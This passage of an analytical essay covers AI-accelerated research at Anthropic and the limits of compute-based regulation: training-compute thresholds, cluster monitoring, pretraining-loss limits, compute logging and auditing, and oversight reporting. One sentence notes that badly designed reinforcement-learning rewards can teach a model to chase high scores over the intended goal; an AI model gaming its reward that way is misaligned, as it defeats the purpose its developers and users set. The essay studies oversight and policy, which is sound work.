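Research compute includes all the computation used for experiments as well as the final training run. If it stays constant, twelve times as much labour speeds up progress about fourfold, and doubling the speed takes 3.5 times as much labour. If research compute grows with labour, doubling both doubles the speed. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to buy more research compute as AI made its staff more productive. Once he allows for this, his estimate of AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. This is consistent with METR's finding about training compute, but it makes computation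 a much more important cause of the acceleration than that finding first suggests.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now thinks it clearly more likely that AI will soon automate AI research. He is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating with a fixed amount of computation. For that to happen, better models would have to do more research, the research would have to go faster despite limited computers, and faster research would have to produce better models again. He thinks a doubling of speed rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, but that computation could still become a limit later.

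Davidson also raises the possibility that many important algorithms show their advantage only at large scale, as the transformer did. AI agents that rely on small experiments could then miss the best ones, so progress could be slow even with a single template. Even without runaway acceleration, he expects automated research to make progress two to three times faster, which he thinks is already more than society can handle.

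METR's finding weakens the argument that deep learning is many methods and general intelligence is therefore far off. If AI helps researchers fill the slots of the template, a long list of missing methods need not mean a long wait. The finding is also weaker support than it might seem for the argument that deep learning is one algorithm and general intelligence is therefore near. Anthropic's progress apparently sped up because its researchers changed what they did, not because they ran a finished algorithm on computing power that was growing faster than before.

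### Rules based on training compute

Several laws use the number of operations in a training run to decide which models they cover. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and California's SB 53 defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10^26. Developers can estimate this number before they finish a model, while the model's abilities may become clear only afterwards. But the number is a good guide to capability only as long as algorithms stay roughly the same.

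If the computation needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 1.7 × 10^25 next year and less than 3 × 10^24 the year after. Lowering a legal threshold tenfold would therefore offset about 15 months of this decline. The sixfold figure is very uncertain, so this only roughly indicates how quickly such a rule could go out of date.

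McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 training FLOPs alone would miss some very capable models, since most of Anthropic's 2026 releases already fall below it. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that the company has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June, and that McCandlish expects the lower limit to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because Anthropic trains more efficiently.

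International agreements face a harder version of the problem, because some proposals depend on monitoring large computing clusters. backslashN describes one called Plan A, which would allow researchers to publish better algorithms on the assumption that inspectors could watch every cluster powerful enough to exploit them. If small clusters become powerful enough, publication would help the people whom nobody is monitoring. Gains that appear only at large scale would weaken this effect but not remove it, since a small developer could not get the full benefit of a new method.

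Pachocki has proposed that companies agree on limits on pretraining loss, a measure that reflects better algorithms as well as more computation. A company would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but objected that reinforcement learning can raise capability without changing the loss. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index with almost the same loss, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. A limit on loss would also have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Developers who could not lower the loss might rely more heavily on reinforcement learning, in which badly designed rewards can teach a model to pursue high scores instead of the intended goal.

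Kaplan prefers a combination of measures, including tests of the finished model, independent auditors inside the company, and a delay before developers use a new model to build its successor. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee its actions, and how they divide their computing power.

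Regulators could also limit research compute, an option Tadepalli's analysis supports. Companies need computers to discover better algorithms, so such a limit would slow algorithmic progress, whereas a threshold for single training runs only determines which models the law covers. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest that companies log what each chip is doing and publish the totals. In their example, a company that agreed to slow down would cut capabilities research from 66% to 20% of its compute and use about half to serve customers. They admit that simple logging would not withstand determined cheating, but think stronger auditing could reduce the error to as little as about 6%.

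All these rules assume that dangerous progress requires a lot of computation somewhere. If Byrnes is right that general intelligence has a simple core, which a small team could develop in a few dozen person-years, that team might use too few computers to fall under any threshold or audit.
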